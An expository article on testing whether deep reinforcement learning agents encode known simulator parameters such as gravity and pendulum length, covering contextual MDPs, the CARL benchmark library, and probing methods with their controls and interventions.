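# Using known environment parameters to test what deep reinforcement learning agents represent

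## Environments with known parameters, and why an agent might need to represent them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its actions with a neural network. Much of the training takes place in simulators, because trial and error on real machines is slow and can damage them. A simulator's programmers set the strength of gravity, the friction of the floor and the length of a robot's leg as numbers. They therefore know the exact values, even when the agent is not given them, and can test whether the trained network represents them.

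Such experiments can help show whether an agent learns what its environment is like as a by-product of learning to act in it, or whether engineers should train the two abilities separately. The first question is when an agent needs to represent the parameters of its environment at all.

### Agents, policies and memory

At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$. The agent picks an action $a_t$, receives a number, the reward $r_t$, and finds itself in a new state $s_{t+1}$. A run of such steps from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards to come:

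$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, the rewards and $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The intuition, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the state should sum up everything the agent needs to make a good choice.

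Often the agent receives only an observation, not the full state. For example, a single camera frame shows where a pendulum is but not how fast it is moving. The best action may then depend on the whole history of observations and actions. Working out exactly what that history implies about the unseen state usually takes too much computation, so deep reinforcement learning methods compress the history into a learned vector, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

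A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights. A recurrent network also carries a vector of activations from one time step to the next as its memory. The activations at any layer or memory cell form a representation, which researchers inspect.

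### Context features and state variables

An ordinary MDP describes one environment. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, wanted a model for many related ones. Their leading example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender, location and device, none of which the site may know. They defined a contextual MDP as a tuple $(\mathcal{C},\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},\mathcal{M})$, in which $\mathcal{M}$ assigns an MDP to every context $c$ in the set $\mathcal{C}$:

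$$\mathcal{M}(c)=(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},p^{c},r^{c},\pi_0^{c}).$$

All these MDPs share the same states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$, but their transition probabilities $p^c$, rewards $r^c$ and distributions of starting states $\pi_0^c$ may differ. The environment picks a context at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end.

One could also include the context in the state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this, writing states as $(s,c)$ and requiring $c$ to stay fixed within an episode. The two formulations describe the same problems. Hallak and colleagues preferred theirs because including the context splits the state space into disconnected parts, one per context, and they thought such a model would generalise less well.

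The individual parameters in a context are context features. A pendulum shows how they differ from state variables. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, give the equations for a standard simulated one:

$$\dot\theta_{k+1}=\dot\theta_k+\Big(-\frac{3g}{2l}\sin(\theta_k+\pi)+\frac{3}{ml^2}\,u_k\Big)\Delta t,\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\dot\theta_{k+1}\,\Delta t.$$

The angle $\theta$ (zero when the pendulum stands upright) and the angular velocity $\dot\theta$ change at every step $k$, so they are state variables. The torque $u$ is the action. The context features are gravity $g$, length $l$, mass $m$ and the simulator's time step $\Delta t$, which stay the same throughout the episode.

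Setting the large bracket to zero gives the torque that exactly cancels gravity at a given angle, $u=-\tfrac{1}{2}mgl\sin\theta$. A pendulum twice as long needs twice the torque in the same state, so an agent might benefit from knowing the length. Gravity, length and mass affect the motion only through $g/l$ and $ml^2$. Doubling gravity and length while quartering the mass therefore leaves every motion unchanged. An agent could not tell these two pendulums apart from their movements, and it would not need to, because the right torque is also the same.

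Whether a quantity counts as context depends on the set-up. In a robot example from *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), the mass of the robot's load is context because it stays fixed for the episode, while the friction of the ground is a state variable because it changes during the episode. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, would extend the term to quantities that change gradually within an episode, such as a battery's charge. Under Hallak and colleagues' definition, those remain state variables.

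Context is visible when the agent receives it as an input, and the problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning with $(s,c)$ in place of $s$, as *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out. When context is hidden, the agent has to infer it from how the environment responds. The best policy then depends on the current state and on the probability of each context given the agent's experience so far (*MATE*, 2026). There are also cases in between. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark library of the same name, mentions that an agent may know about a broken leg, may measure the friction of a floor with some error, and may have no way to observe the mass of an outside object.

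### One action in three contexts

To show why context can matter, Benjamins and colleagues use a problem with three states, three contexts and a choice between two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. In the original context, $a_0$ leads to state $S_1$, which gives a reward of 10. The second context changes the transitions, so that $a_0$ leads to $S_2$ and a reward of 1. The third changes the rewards, so that $a_0$ still leads to $S_1$, but $S_1$ gives a reward of 1. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that $a_1$ leads to the other state and earns the other reward.

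| Context | What changed | $a_0$ leads to | Reward for $a_0$ | Reward for $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | $S_1$ | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | transitions | $S_2$ | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | rewards | $S_1$ | 1 | 10 |

Suppose the three contexts are equally likely and the agent cannot see which one it is in. Always playing $a_0$ earns 4 on average, always playing $a_1$ earns 7, and mixing the two at random earns something in between. An agent that sees the context earns 10 every time. The difference of 3 between that agent and one that always plays $a_1$ is an example of what Benjamins and colleagues call the optimality gap, which is the best possible return in each context minus the policy's return, averaged over contexts.

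An agent with memory can recover most of this loss if it faces the same choice again within an episode. It plays $a_1$ first, stays with it after a reward of 10 and switches after a reward of 1. It averages 7 on the first attempt, when it does not yet know the context, and 10 on all later ones. Hallak and colleagues likewise noted that some loss is certain in each new episode until the agent has identified the context.

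Benjamins and colleagues generalise the example into the theorem that a policy optimal in every context is only guaranteed to exist if it takes the context as an input, $\pi:\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{C}\to\mathcal{A}$. The proof compares two contexts state by state. If a state can occur in only one of them, the policy can use the best action for that context. If it can occur in both and some action is best in both, the policy can use that action. A policy built this way is optimal in both contexts unless there is a conflict state, which can occur in both but has no action that is best in both. A policy that takes only the state as input must behave identically there in either context, so it is suboptimal in at least one. A policy that also takes $c$ as input avoids the conflict by following the best policy for that context.

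This modest result compares policies that see only the state with policies that see both the state and the context. It leaves out policies with memory, which matter most when the context is hidden. It also concerns only which policies exist. Experiments are needed to determine whether training finds them and, if it does, what the network encodes.

### Where the context makes no difference

The theorem does not apply when one action is best in every context. This is partly true of the toy problem, where contexts 2 and 3 call for the same action, so the agent only has to tell context 1 from the other two. Identifying the exact context takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of information, while choosing the right action takes about 0.92. Gu and colleagues build their theory on this difference. They call an encoding "observation sufficient" if it keeps everything the agent's experience reveals about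 the context, and "control sufficient" if some policy using it can do as well as one that sees the context. The difference between the two is information about the context that doesn't affect what the agent should do. *C-IDS* (2026) removes this information at the outset by deleting one of any two contexts whose best policies are nearly interchangeable.

The agent also does not need an extra input or a memory when its observations already reveal the context. In the maze game of Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, the layout changes from level to level, but the agent sees all of it on the screen. Benjamins and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They suspect that most generalisation in reinforcement learning relies on observations revealing the context, though they doubt that this is dependable.

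*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives a good reason for the doubt. Context that is visible in principle can still be hidden in practice from an agent with limited experience. In the paper's example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo using a hand-drawn map. The map shows the right enclosure unambiguously, so formally nothing is hidden, but the robot has learned to read maps from a limited number of zoos and will misread some new ones. It could instead peek through the windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time and is the better plan if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly. Standard training never teaches the robot to peek, because the robot makes no mistakes on the training maps.

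At the opposite extreme, Biedenkapp describes a problem with two numbered contexts and two numbered actions, where the reward is 1 if the action's number differs from the context's and 0 if they match. When the contexts are equally likely, every policy that ignores the context gets an average reward of one half. A physical counterpart is actuator inversion, where the same motor command has opposite effects in different episodes. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) compared agents on tasks with actuator inversion and on tasks with milder variation in gravity, friction or motor strength. They trained each agent on 20 contexts per task and rescaled the returns using fixed bounds for each task, with higher scores being better.

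| Agent | Mild variation: one policy can serve all contexts | Incompatible contexts: no single policy can |
|---|---|---|
| Context hidden, no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Context visible as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Context hidden, recurrent memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The drop to 0.41 is less striking than it looks, since Benad and colleagues sorted the tasks partly by how well agents without context did on them. The recurrent agent also had a different training algorithm and a much larger network. Its score on the incompatible tasks is still informative, because it could not observe which way the controls worked and no fixed response to the state would have worked, so its memory must have carried some information about the context. The left-hand column does not support the same inference. Where gravity varies and an agent without memory does about as well as the others, good behaviour is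 not evidence for or against the network encoding gravity. Finding out requires examining the network's activations, for instance with a probe, a small model trained to predict the known value from them.

### Learning a representation and learning a policy

An agent can represent a parameter without using it to choose actions. For example, its memory might encode the length of the pendulum to the nearest centimetre even though the later layers make no use of it. An agent might also balance every pendulum it meets with only a rough distinction between heavy and light ones.

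Training on reward alone mixes the two kinds of learning, because the same signal adjusts every weight in the network, from the layers that process observations to the layers that select actions. The return drops whether the agent misjudges the pendulum's length or judges it correctly and then pushes too hard, so the return alone is not enough to tell which went wrong. The two also affect each other during training, because the policy determines what the agent experiences and therefore what evidence it gets about the length. In 2021, Benjamins and colleagues made a related criticism of games like the Procgen maze, where a score reflects both how well an agent extracts the layout from the image and how well its behaviour carries over to new layouts. They proposed studying the two separately, in environments where the true parameters are available for comparison.

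Benad and colleagues trained a context encoder only to predict the next change in state, and blocked the reward signal from altering it. Their full method averaged 0.79 over all tasks, compared with 0.73 for the recurrent agent and 0.73 for the agent with context as an extra input. Yet by their measurements, its encoding carried less information about the true context than the encodings of their simpler variants, which scored lower. They attribute the gain to compression, with the encoder keeping the direction of the controls and blurring details such as mass.

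That finding points to the main argument against separation. Reward is the training signal that reflects which differences between environments matter for the task, so an encoder trained without it could use its capacity to tell context 2 from context 3. The argument for separation is that reward provides only a single number per step, while predicting the next state or the simulator's own parameters gives the network far more to learn from. Experiments are needed to decide which argument is stronger. With known parameters, researchers can test whether any trained agent's network encodes the context when reward was the only training signal, and whether the agent acts better if engineers train that encoding separately.

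## How to test whether a network encodes a known parameter

Suppose a researcher has trained an agent to balance pendulums under varying gravity, without giving it the value of gravity, and wants to know whether its memory encodes that value. The standard tool is a probe, which predicts the value from the agent's activations. Training a probe requires the true values. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) notes that researchers do not always have these, but they do in a simulator. Training the probe is then easier than finding out why it succeeded or failed, which takes most of the effort.

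### The procedure

1. Sample the contexts. Benjamins and colleagues draw a context feature from a normal distribution centred on its default value, with a standard deviation of 10%, 25% or 50% of that value. Their pendulum has a default gravity of 10 m/s², so the standard deviation is 1, 2.5 or 5. If several features vary, they should vary independently. Otherwise a probe could predict gravity from an encoding of length.
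2. Freeze the agent's weights and run it for several episodes in each context, from different starting positions.
3. At every step $t$, record the activations $z_t$ at the chosen layer or memory cell, along with the true value $c$. It helps to save the observations and actions too, because some of the controls need them.
4. Set some contexts aside for testing and train the probe on the others. The simplest probe is linear, $\hat c_t = w\cdot z_t + b$, with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise the squared error.
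5. Score the probe on the test contexts, separately for each time step.

A layer that receives only the current observation usually cannot encode hidden context, so researchers often probe recurrent memory instead, as they did with OpenAI's robot hand. Evidence about the context builds up over an episode, so the probe needs a separate score for each step. It should do no better than guessing at the first step and improve from there. If it does well immediately, the information is coming from somewhere else, such as a starting position that depends on the context.

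Freezing the agent matters because further training could create the encoding the researcher is looking for or damage an existing one. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this argument for models of physical systems and recommends training only a linear probe on the unchanged network.

### Scoring the probe

Researchers often sort a parameter into a few classes, such as weak, normal and strong gravity. Accuracy alone then says little. If 80% of the pendulums have normal gravity, a probe that always answers "normal" is right 80% of the time. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, compares the probe's accuracy, $acc$, with the accuracy of always guessing the commonest class, $maj$. The difference $acc-maj$ is the gap over the majority baseline. Dividing it by the largest possible gap gives the recovery:

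$$\text{recovery}=\frac{acc-maj}{1-maj}.$$

A recovery of 0 means accuracy is no better than the baseline, and 1 means it is perfect. An accuracy of 90% gives a recovery of 0.8 if the most common class makes up half the data, but only 0.5 if it makes up 80%. Allchin also reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

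For a continuous parameter the usual measure is $R^2$, which compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the mean $\bar c$:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(c_i-\hat c_i)^2}{\sum_i(c_i-\bar c)^2}.$$

A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, guessing the mean gives 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing the mean has a negative $R^2$. The score also depends on how much the parameter varies. Suppose a probe has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1 m/s² in gravity. With the three spreads that Benjamins and colleagues use, its $R^2$ would be 0, 0.84 and 0.96, although the probe is equally precise each time. It therefore helps to report the error in physical units as well. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) does this for simulated pendulums, carts and robot arms, with errors in degrees, centimetres and metres per second.

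Mutual information measures how much the activations $Z$ reduce uncertainty about the context $C$, in bits:

$$I(C;Z)=H(C)-H(C\mid Z).$$

Here $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the context before the activations are known, and $H(C\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Researchers can rarely calculate $H(C\mid Z)$ exactly, so they train a probe that outputs a probability $q(c\mid z)$ for each class and use its average loss, $-\log_2 q(c\mid z)$, instead. Apart from sampling error, this gives a lower bound on the mutual information $H(C)-H(C\mid Z)$, because a better probe might extract more.

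An agent that has learned everything it needs can still get middling scores on these measures. In the toy problem with three equally likely contexts, an agent can play perfectly by separating context 1 from the other two and nothing more. The best probe on that agent's activations is always right in context 1 and right half the time in the others, so its accuracy is 2/3. Since guessing gives 1/3, the recovery is only 0.5. The mutual information is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58.

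### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). According to *LiND-JEPA* (2026), a linear probe tests whether information is linearly accessible, while a nonlinear probe can also find information that is present but entangled with other things.

Linear access matters because the next layer of the agent's network first computes weighted sums of the same activations. If a linear probe can recover gravity, a single unit in that layer could too. But later layers can also compute nonlinear functions, so a failed linear probe does not show that they cannot use the information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrate this with a planner that controls a cart and pole using the true simulator. After they scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear transformation, linear probes recovered it poorly, while nonlinear probes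 recovered it perfectly. The planner's reward depended on the accuracy of its predictions, not on the linear probe's score.

In practice, linear and MLP probes can score almost the same. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes probes for the position of an agent that moves between two rooms. On one encoder, the linear probe had an $R^2$ of 0.9977 and the MLP probe 0.9994. On a second encoder, the scores were 0.9971 and 0.9994, so the two encoders differed slightly with the linear probe but not with the MLP. Comparisons between networks therefore need the same kind of probe on the same data.

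A probe's score also depends on how much data it is trained on. *PhyLatent* (2026) compares two encoders on a task in which a simulated robot moves a cube. With 1% of the training data, linear probes had an $R^2$ of 0.27 for one encoder and 0.61 for the other. With all of it, the scores were 0.74 and 0.87. Much of the gap at 1% was therefore due to how quickly a probe could learn to read the encodings, and less of it to what a probe could eventually read. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) captures both ease of learning and final accuracy in one measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that is complicated or needs many examples uses more bits, even if it ends up accurate.

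### Ways to get a good score for the wrong reason

| Why the probe might succeed | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Test contexts also appear in the training data | New contexts for testing; random labels | The probe can learn random labels too |
| The current observation reveals the parameter | The same probe on raw observations | It scores about as well |
| The agent behaves differently in each context | Data from a fixed random policy | The score drops |
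| The probe does the inference itself | The same probe on an untrained network | It scores about as well |

Gravity is the same at every step of an episode, so if researchers split the data by individual steps, steps from the same episode will end up in both the training and test sets, and the probe can do well by recognising the episode. Allchin and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this by keeping each episode on one side of the split. A test for a context feature should go further and keep each context on one side, because several episodes may use the same pendulum. *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a study of networks that learn new tasks from examples in their input, does the equivalent by training the probe on 90% of 600 tasks and testing it on the other 10%. *The Observer Effect in World Models* sets a harder test by using physical parameters, such as a star's mass, that fall outside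 the range on which the model itself was trained.

Splitting by context also shows how little data there is. A hundred pendulums observed for a thousand steps each provide 100 values of gravity, not 100,000. A linear probe on a memory of 128 units has 129 adjustable numbers, so it could typically fit any labels if trained on one activation vector from each of 80 pendulums. Researchers often limit this by penalising large weights, but they need data separate from the test set to choose the strength of the penalty. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) tries 20 combinations of probe settings, picks the best on validation data, and uses cross-validation that keeps related samples together.

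Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word got a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on parts of speech minus accuracy on the control task.

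| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but over 20 points more accurate on random tags. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

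To adapt this to pendulums, a researcher would give each pendulum a random label and keep it for all of that pendulum's episodes. This control is informative only when the same pendulums appear in training and testing. No probe can predict the random labels of new pendulums better than chance, so testing on new pendulums already rules out memorisation. Neither the control nor testing on new pendulums detects a probe that computes gravity itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism of control tasks. The best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may be trivial in a way that the real task is not.

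It is easy to see how a probe could do the inference. Suppose length and mass are fixed at 1, and the agent's memory simply stores the last angle $\theta$, the last torque $u$ and the resulting change in angular velocity $\Delta\dot\theta$ over a time step $\Delta t$. Gravity then follows from the equation of motion:

$$g=\frac{\Delta\dot\theta/\Delta t-3u}{1.5\,\sin\theta}.$$

A strong enough probe could learn this formula. Its success would show that the memory keeps recent observations, not that the agent has estimated gravity. A copy of the network with random weights is a useful control, because an untrained recurrent network also carries traces of its recent inputs. If a probe does just as well on this copy, the score is not evidence that training taught the agent anything about gravity. Hewitt and Liang recommend using such baselines together with control tasks.

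Sometimes the agent can observe the parameter directly and does not need to infer it. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) examines a model of how ships navigate the Arctic, which summarises each ship in a vector based on three of its episodes. Linear probes could read the ship's fixed features from this vector, but those features were observable, and the paper concludes that the probes do not establish that the vector contains useful hidden information. Training the same probe on the raw observations shows how well the parameter can be read without the network. When the probe is testing a network's memory, a fairer comparison is a probe trained on a short window of recent observations and actions.

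An agent's behaviour can also reveal the context. If an agent balances the pendulum under weak gravity and drops it under strong gravity, a probe could predict gravity from whether the pendulum is hanging down, even if the agent never estimated gravity. Researchers can avoid this by collecting data with a random policy that chooses actions the same way in every context, then running the recorded observations through the frozen agent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider collect 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each environment, using random actions that vary smoothly and include occasional strong bursts, so that the data cover many states. Allchin compares probes on random play with probes on the agent's own play, and finds that the agent's own play inflated some of the scores.

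Random play may take the agent into states it never reached in training, where its memory works badly. It also removes any actions the agent takes to find out about its environment, such as a test push at the start. Stronger gravity makes the pendulum hang down more often under random actions too, so the comparison with raw observations is still necessary. It makes sense to report results for both kinds of data.

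Another option is to shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts the label. The study shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so a control probe trained on the shuffled labels can use only position. With pendulums, one could shuffle the gravity labels among moments with nearly the same angle and velocity. If the probe trained on the true labels still does better than the control, it is using more than the pendulum's current angle and velocity.

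### When the agent cannot know the parameter

A probe can also fail through no fault of the agent. Since $\sin(\theta+\pi)=-\sin\theta$, the simulator's equation for the pendulum gives an angular acceleration of

$$\ddot\theta=\frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta+\frac{3u}{ml^2}.$$

Doubling gravity and length and quartering the mass, as before, changes the default values $(g,l,m)=(10,1,1)$ to $(20,2,0.25)$, but the acceleration is $15\sin\theta+3u$ for both pendulums. If they start in the same position and the agent observes only their motion, its activations are identical, and any probe must predict the same gravity for both. The true values are 10 and 20, so the probe's average error across the two is at least 5, however good the agent is. Failing to decode $g$ is therefore not evidence of a flaw in this agent. A fair test would use $g/l$ and $ml^2$, which can be inferred from the motion.

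The probe's score for gravity need not be zero, because the sampled contexts are not all equally confusable. Suppose $\log g$, $\log l$ and $\log m$ vary independently, with normal distributions of equal variance, and the agent works out $g/l$ and $ml^2$ perfectly. The motion stays the same when $\log g$ and $\log l$ rise by some amount and $\log m$ falls by twice that amount. This change is in the direction $(1,1,-2)$, whose squared length is $1+1+4=6$. Variation in that direction is invisible to the agent, and it accounts for 1/6 of the variance of $\log g$, 1/6 of that of $\log l$ and 4/6 of that of $\log m$. The best possible scores are therefore:

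| Probe target | Highest possible $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\log g$ | 0.83 |
| $\log l$ | 0.83 |
| $\log m$ | 0.33 |
| $\log(g/l)$ | 1 |
| $\log(ml^2)$ | 1 |

In this set-up, an $R^2$ of 0.33 for mass would be a perfect result. If only gravity varied, a probe for $g$ could reach 1, but there would be no way to tell whether the network encoded $g$ or $g/l$.

What the agent can learn also depends on what it sees and does. If its camera showed the pendulum to scale, it could read off the length and work out the other two values. If it never applied any torque, it would learn nothing about $ml^2$. Near the upright position, $\sin\theta$ is close to zero and gravity has little effect, so an agent that starts upright and balances well gets only weak evidence about $g/l$. More generally, *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, short stretches of experience are enough to recover a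 hidden context, but only up to an equivalence class, a set of alternatives that the data cannot distinguish.

Even when experience determines the parameter, the network may be unable to store it. Allchin checks for this by training the same architecture with the true answers. If the supervised network succeeds and the reinforcement learning agent does not, the limitation is in what the agent learned. If the evidence is incomplete, the agent's justified belief (the probability of each value given what the agent has observed) is a better target for the probe than the true value.

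### Changing the activations to test whether the agent uses them

Even with all the controls in place, a probe's good score on new contexts does not show whether the agent uses the information. *RigidBench* (2026), which probes the video-generation model Wan for the positions of simulated objects, makes this point about its own probes. An intervention can test whether the agent uses the information.

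With a linear probe, the smallest edit that changes the predicted value from $\hat c$ to a new value $c'$ is

$$z'=z+\frac{c'-\hat c}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The researcher replaces $z$ with $z'$, runs the rest of the network, and compares the resulting action with the original one. Known physics can be used to predict the difference. For example, if a pendulum with length and mass 1 leans 0.1 radians from upright, the torque needed to cancel gravity is about 0.5 when gravity is 10 and about 1.0 when it is 20. If the policy uses the encoding, changing the encoded gravity from 10 to 20 should increase the agent's torque against the fall by roughly 0.5, even though the real pendulum has not changed.

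Almost any large change to the activations will alter the action, so the edit needs a comparison. Allchin uses an edit of equal size in a random direction. In a memory with 128 units, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so an edit along it hardly changes the probe's prediction. If both edits have the same effect on behaviour, the effect isn't specific to gravity. In Allchin's environments, the hidden rules determine which action an edit should produce, so Allchin measures how often the agent switches to that action.

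Comparing edits of equal size is not always fair, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *RigidBench* addresses this in a related experiment that removes the directions encoding position, and checks that neither the number of directions removed nor the amount of variation in them explains the result. Edits should also stay within the range of sampled contexts. Setting the encoded gravity to 200, for example, would produce activations that the later layers have never received, and the resulting action would be hard to interpret.

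A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the direction that best predicts gravity may not be the one the policy uses, and the network may store the same information elsewhere. A recurrent memory may also correct the edit as soon as new observations arrive, which the researcher can counter by repeating the edit at every step. If the action changes as predicted, and random edits have no such effect, the later layers must respond to something along that direction. This could be gravity itself or something else that varied with gravity in the probe's training data.

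### Several parameters at once

When several parameters are known, researchers can also test whether the network encodes them separately, which is called disentanglement. Ordinary probes do not measure disentanglement. For example, suppose gravity $g$ and length $l$ vary independently and are rescaled to vary equally, and a network has two activations, $z_1=g+l$ and $z_2=g-l$. Linear probes recover both parameters perfectly, since $g=(z_1+z_2)/2$ and $l=(z_1-z_2)/2$, even though each activation mixes the two.

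Echchahed and Castro describe a disentanglement measure from Higgins and colleagues (2016) that would detect the mixing. The researcher draws pairs of samples with the same gravity but different lengths, and pairs with the same length but different gravity, and records how much each activation differs within a pair. A linear classifier then predicts from these differences which parameter each pair shares. If one activation encoded only gravity and the other only length, this would be easy, because the activation encoding the shared parameter would always have a difference of zero. In the mixed network, both activations differ by the same amount in either kind of pair, so the classifier scores 50%, which is chance, even though the probes score 100%.

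Mixing need not make the agent worse at its task, since the next layer can separate the parameters with the same weighted sums as the probes. But it can make interventions ambiguous. If the activations are $z_1=g$ and $z_2=g+l$, the smallest edit that raises the encoded length by 1 lowers $z_1$ by ½ and raises $z_2$ by ½. That also lowers the encoded gravity by ½, so a change in the agent's action could be due to either parameter. Running the probes for all parameters after each edit would reveal this side effect. A researcher could then raise $z_2$ by 1 and leave $z_1$ unchanged instead, which raises the encoded length by 1 without changing the encoded gravity.

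Echchahed and Castro also describe a measure that needs no trained probe. It finds the nearest neighbours of each representation and calculates how far apart their true parameter values are. Small distances mean the network places similar environments close together. The result doesn't depend on the strength of a probe, but activations with a large range can dominate it.

All of these measures are limited by what the agent can know. If an agent observes only a pendulum's motion, a disentanglement test should vary and compare $g/l$ and $ml^2$ rather than $g$, $l$ and $m$ separately.

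## CARL: agents that are told the parameters and agents that are not

To probe an agent for gravity or length, researchers need environments in which they can change those values. For years they modified standard environments by hand. Several studies of generalisation varied the pole length in CartPole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, but each used a different range of lengths, so their results were hard to compare. In 2021, Benjamins and colleagues released CARL, a shared library of adjustable environments. They also used it to compare agents that receive the environment's parameter values, called the context, as input with agents that do not, and drew a conclusion about whether representation and policy should be learned separately.

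### What the library contains

CARL takes existing environments and turns the constants in their code into context features. The 2021 version had 16 environments with a total of 131 context features. Of these features, 98% affected the dynamics, only 5% affected the reward, and 87% were continuous. The 2023 version has 145 features and adds several simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite.

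| Family | Environments | Some of the context features |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control | CartPole, Pendulum, MountainCar, Acrobot | gravity, pole length, time between steps |
| Box2D | lunar lander, two-legged walker, car racing | gravity, engine power, motor torque |
| Brax robots | Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Fetch, two robot arms | torso mass, friction, joint stiffness |
| DeepMind Control (added later) | Walker, Quadruped, Finger, Fish | viscosity, wind, strength of the actuators |
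| Others | Super Mario levels, RNA design | Mario's inertia, the set of target structures |

Users can supply any list of contexts. Benjamins and colleagues usually varied one feature at a time in their experiments, using 100 values sampled around its default. The library also sets bounds that keep the task meaningful. For example, gravity must pull the Fetch robot downwards, because otherwise the robot would float away and could not act. The agent can receive all the context features, only the ones that vary, or none.

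The 2021 paper proposed two uses for the known values beyond training, but left both to future work and measured reward in its own experiments. Researchers could compare an agent's learned representation with the true physical properties of its environment, as a probe does. They could also measure how sensitive a trained policy is to each context feature and use that to predict its behavior in a new environment, such as how often it would choose each action.

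### The pendulum and the lunar lander

The first experiment used Pendulum and DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Benjamins and colleagues trained agents for a million steps with the widest spread of contexts, a standard deviation of 50% of the default value. One group of agents received the varying feature as an input and the other did not. Each condition had five training runs.

Agents that received the context did clearly better than those that did not when gravity, length or mass varied. When the simulator's time step varied, the benefit was small. When the maximum speed varied, the agents that received the context started out worse and only slightly overtook the others later in training. All agents were scored on the same 100 contexts they were trained on, so the experiment tested how well they learned to handle many pendulums but not how well they would handle new ones.

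The lunar lander experiment, in which an agent had to land a spacecraft and only gravity varied, did include new contexts. Benjamins and colleagues sampled 100 training gravities from a normal distribution centred on Mars's gravity, 3.7 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1.45. About 95% of such values lie between 0.9 and 6.5 m/s². The Moon's gravity is within this range, Pluto's is below it, and the gravities of Earth, Neptune and Jupiter are above it. The agents used DQN, an algorithm for discrete actions, and each made 100 test landings per planet. The penalty for a crash was 100 points in training and 10,000 in testing, so one crash in 100 test landings lowered the average score by about 100 points.

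On Mars and the Moon, agents that received gravity as an input earned more reward and crashed less often than agents that did not. Outside the training range, the results were less clear. Crashes were rarest on Pluto, where weak gravity leaves more time to land, but the agents seemed to waste fuel there by preparing for a harder landing. On Earth and Neptune, both kinds of agent sometimes landed successfully but crashed more often than on Mars.

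### Was this evidence for learning the two separately?

The abstract of the 2021 paper describes these results as "first evidence" that separating representation learning from policy learning helps generalisation. The reasoning is that an agent with hidden context has to learn both what its environment is like and how to act in it. An agent that receives the context has to learn only how to act, and it did better.

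The agents with hidden context could not have learned to estimate gravity well under any training method, because their networks, for both DDPG and DQN, were feedforward and received only the current state. For a pendulum, that state is its angle and velocity, which look much the same under weak and strong gravity. High speeds are more common when gravity is strong, so the state contains a little information about gravity, but an agent without memory cannot compare successive states to improve its estimate. The agents with visible context did not learn to estimate gravity either, since they received the exact value.

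The experiment therefore measured how much the information is worth. In terms of average return $R$, the 2021 paper reports one difference and draws a conclusion about another:

$$R_{\text{visible}}-R_{\text{hidden}}\quad\text{was measured, while the claim concerns}\quad R_{\text{separate}}-R_{\text{joint}}.$$

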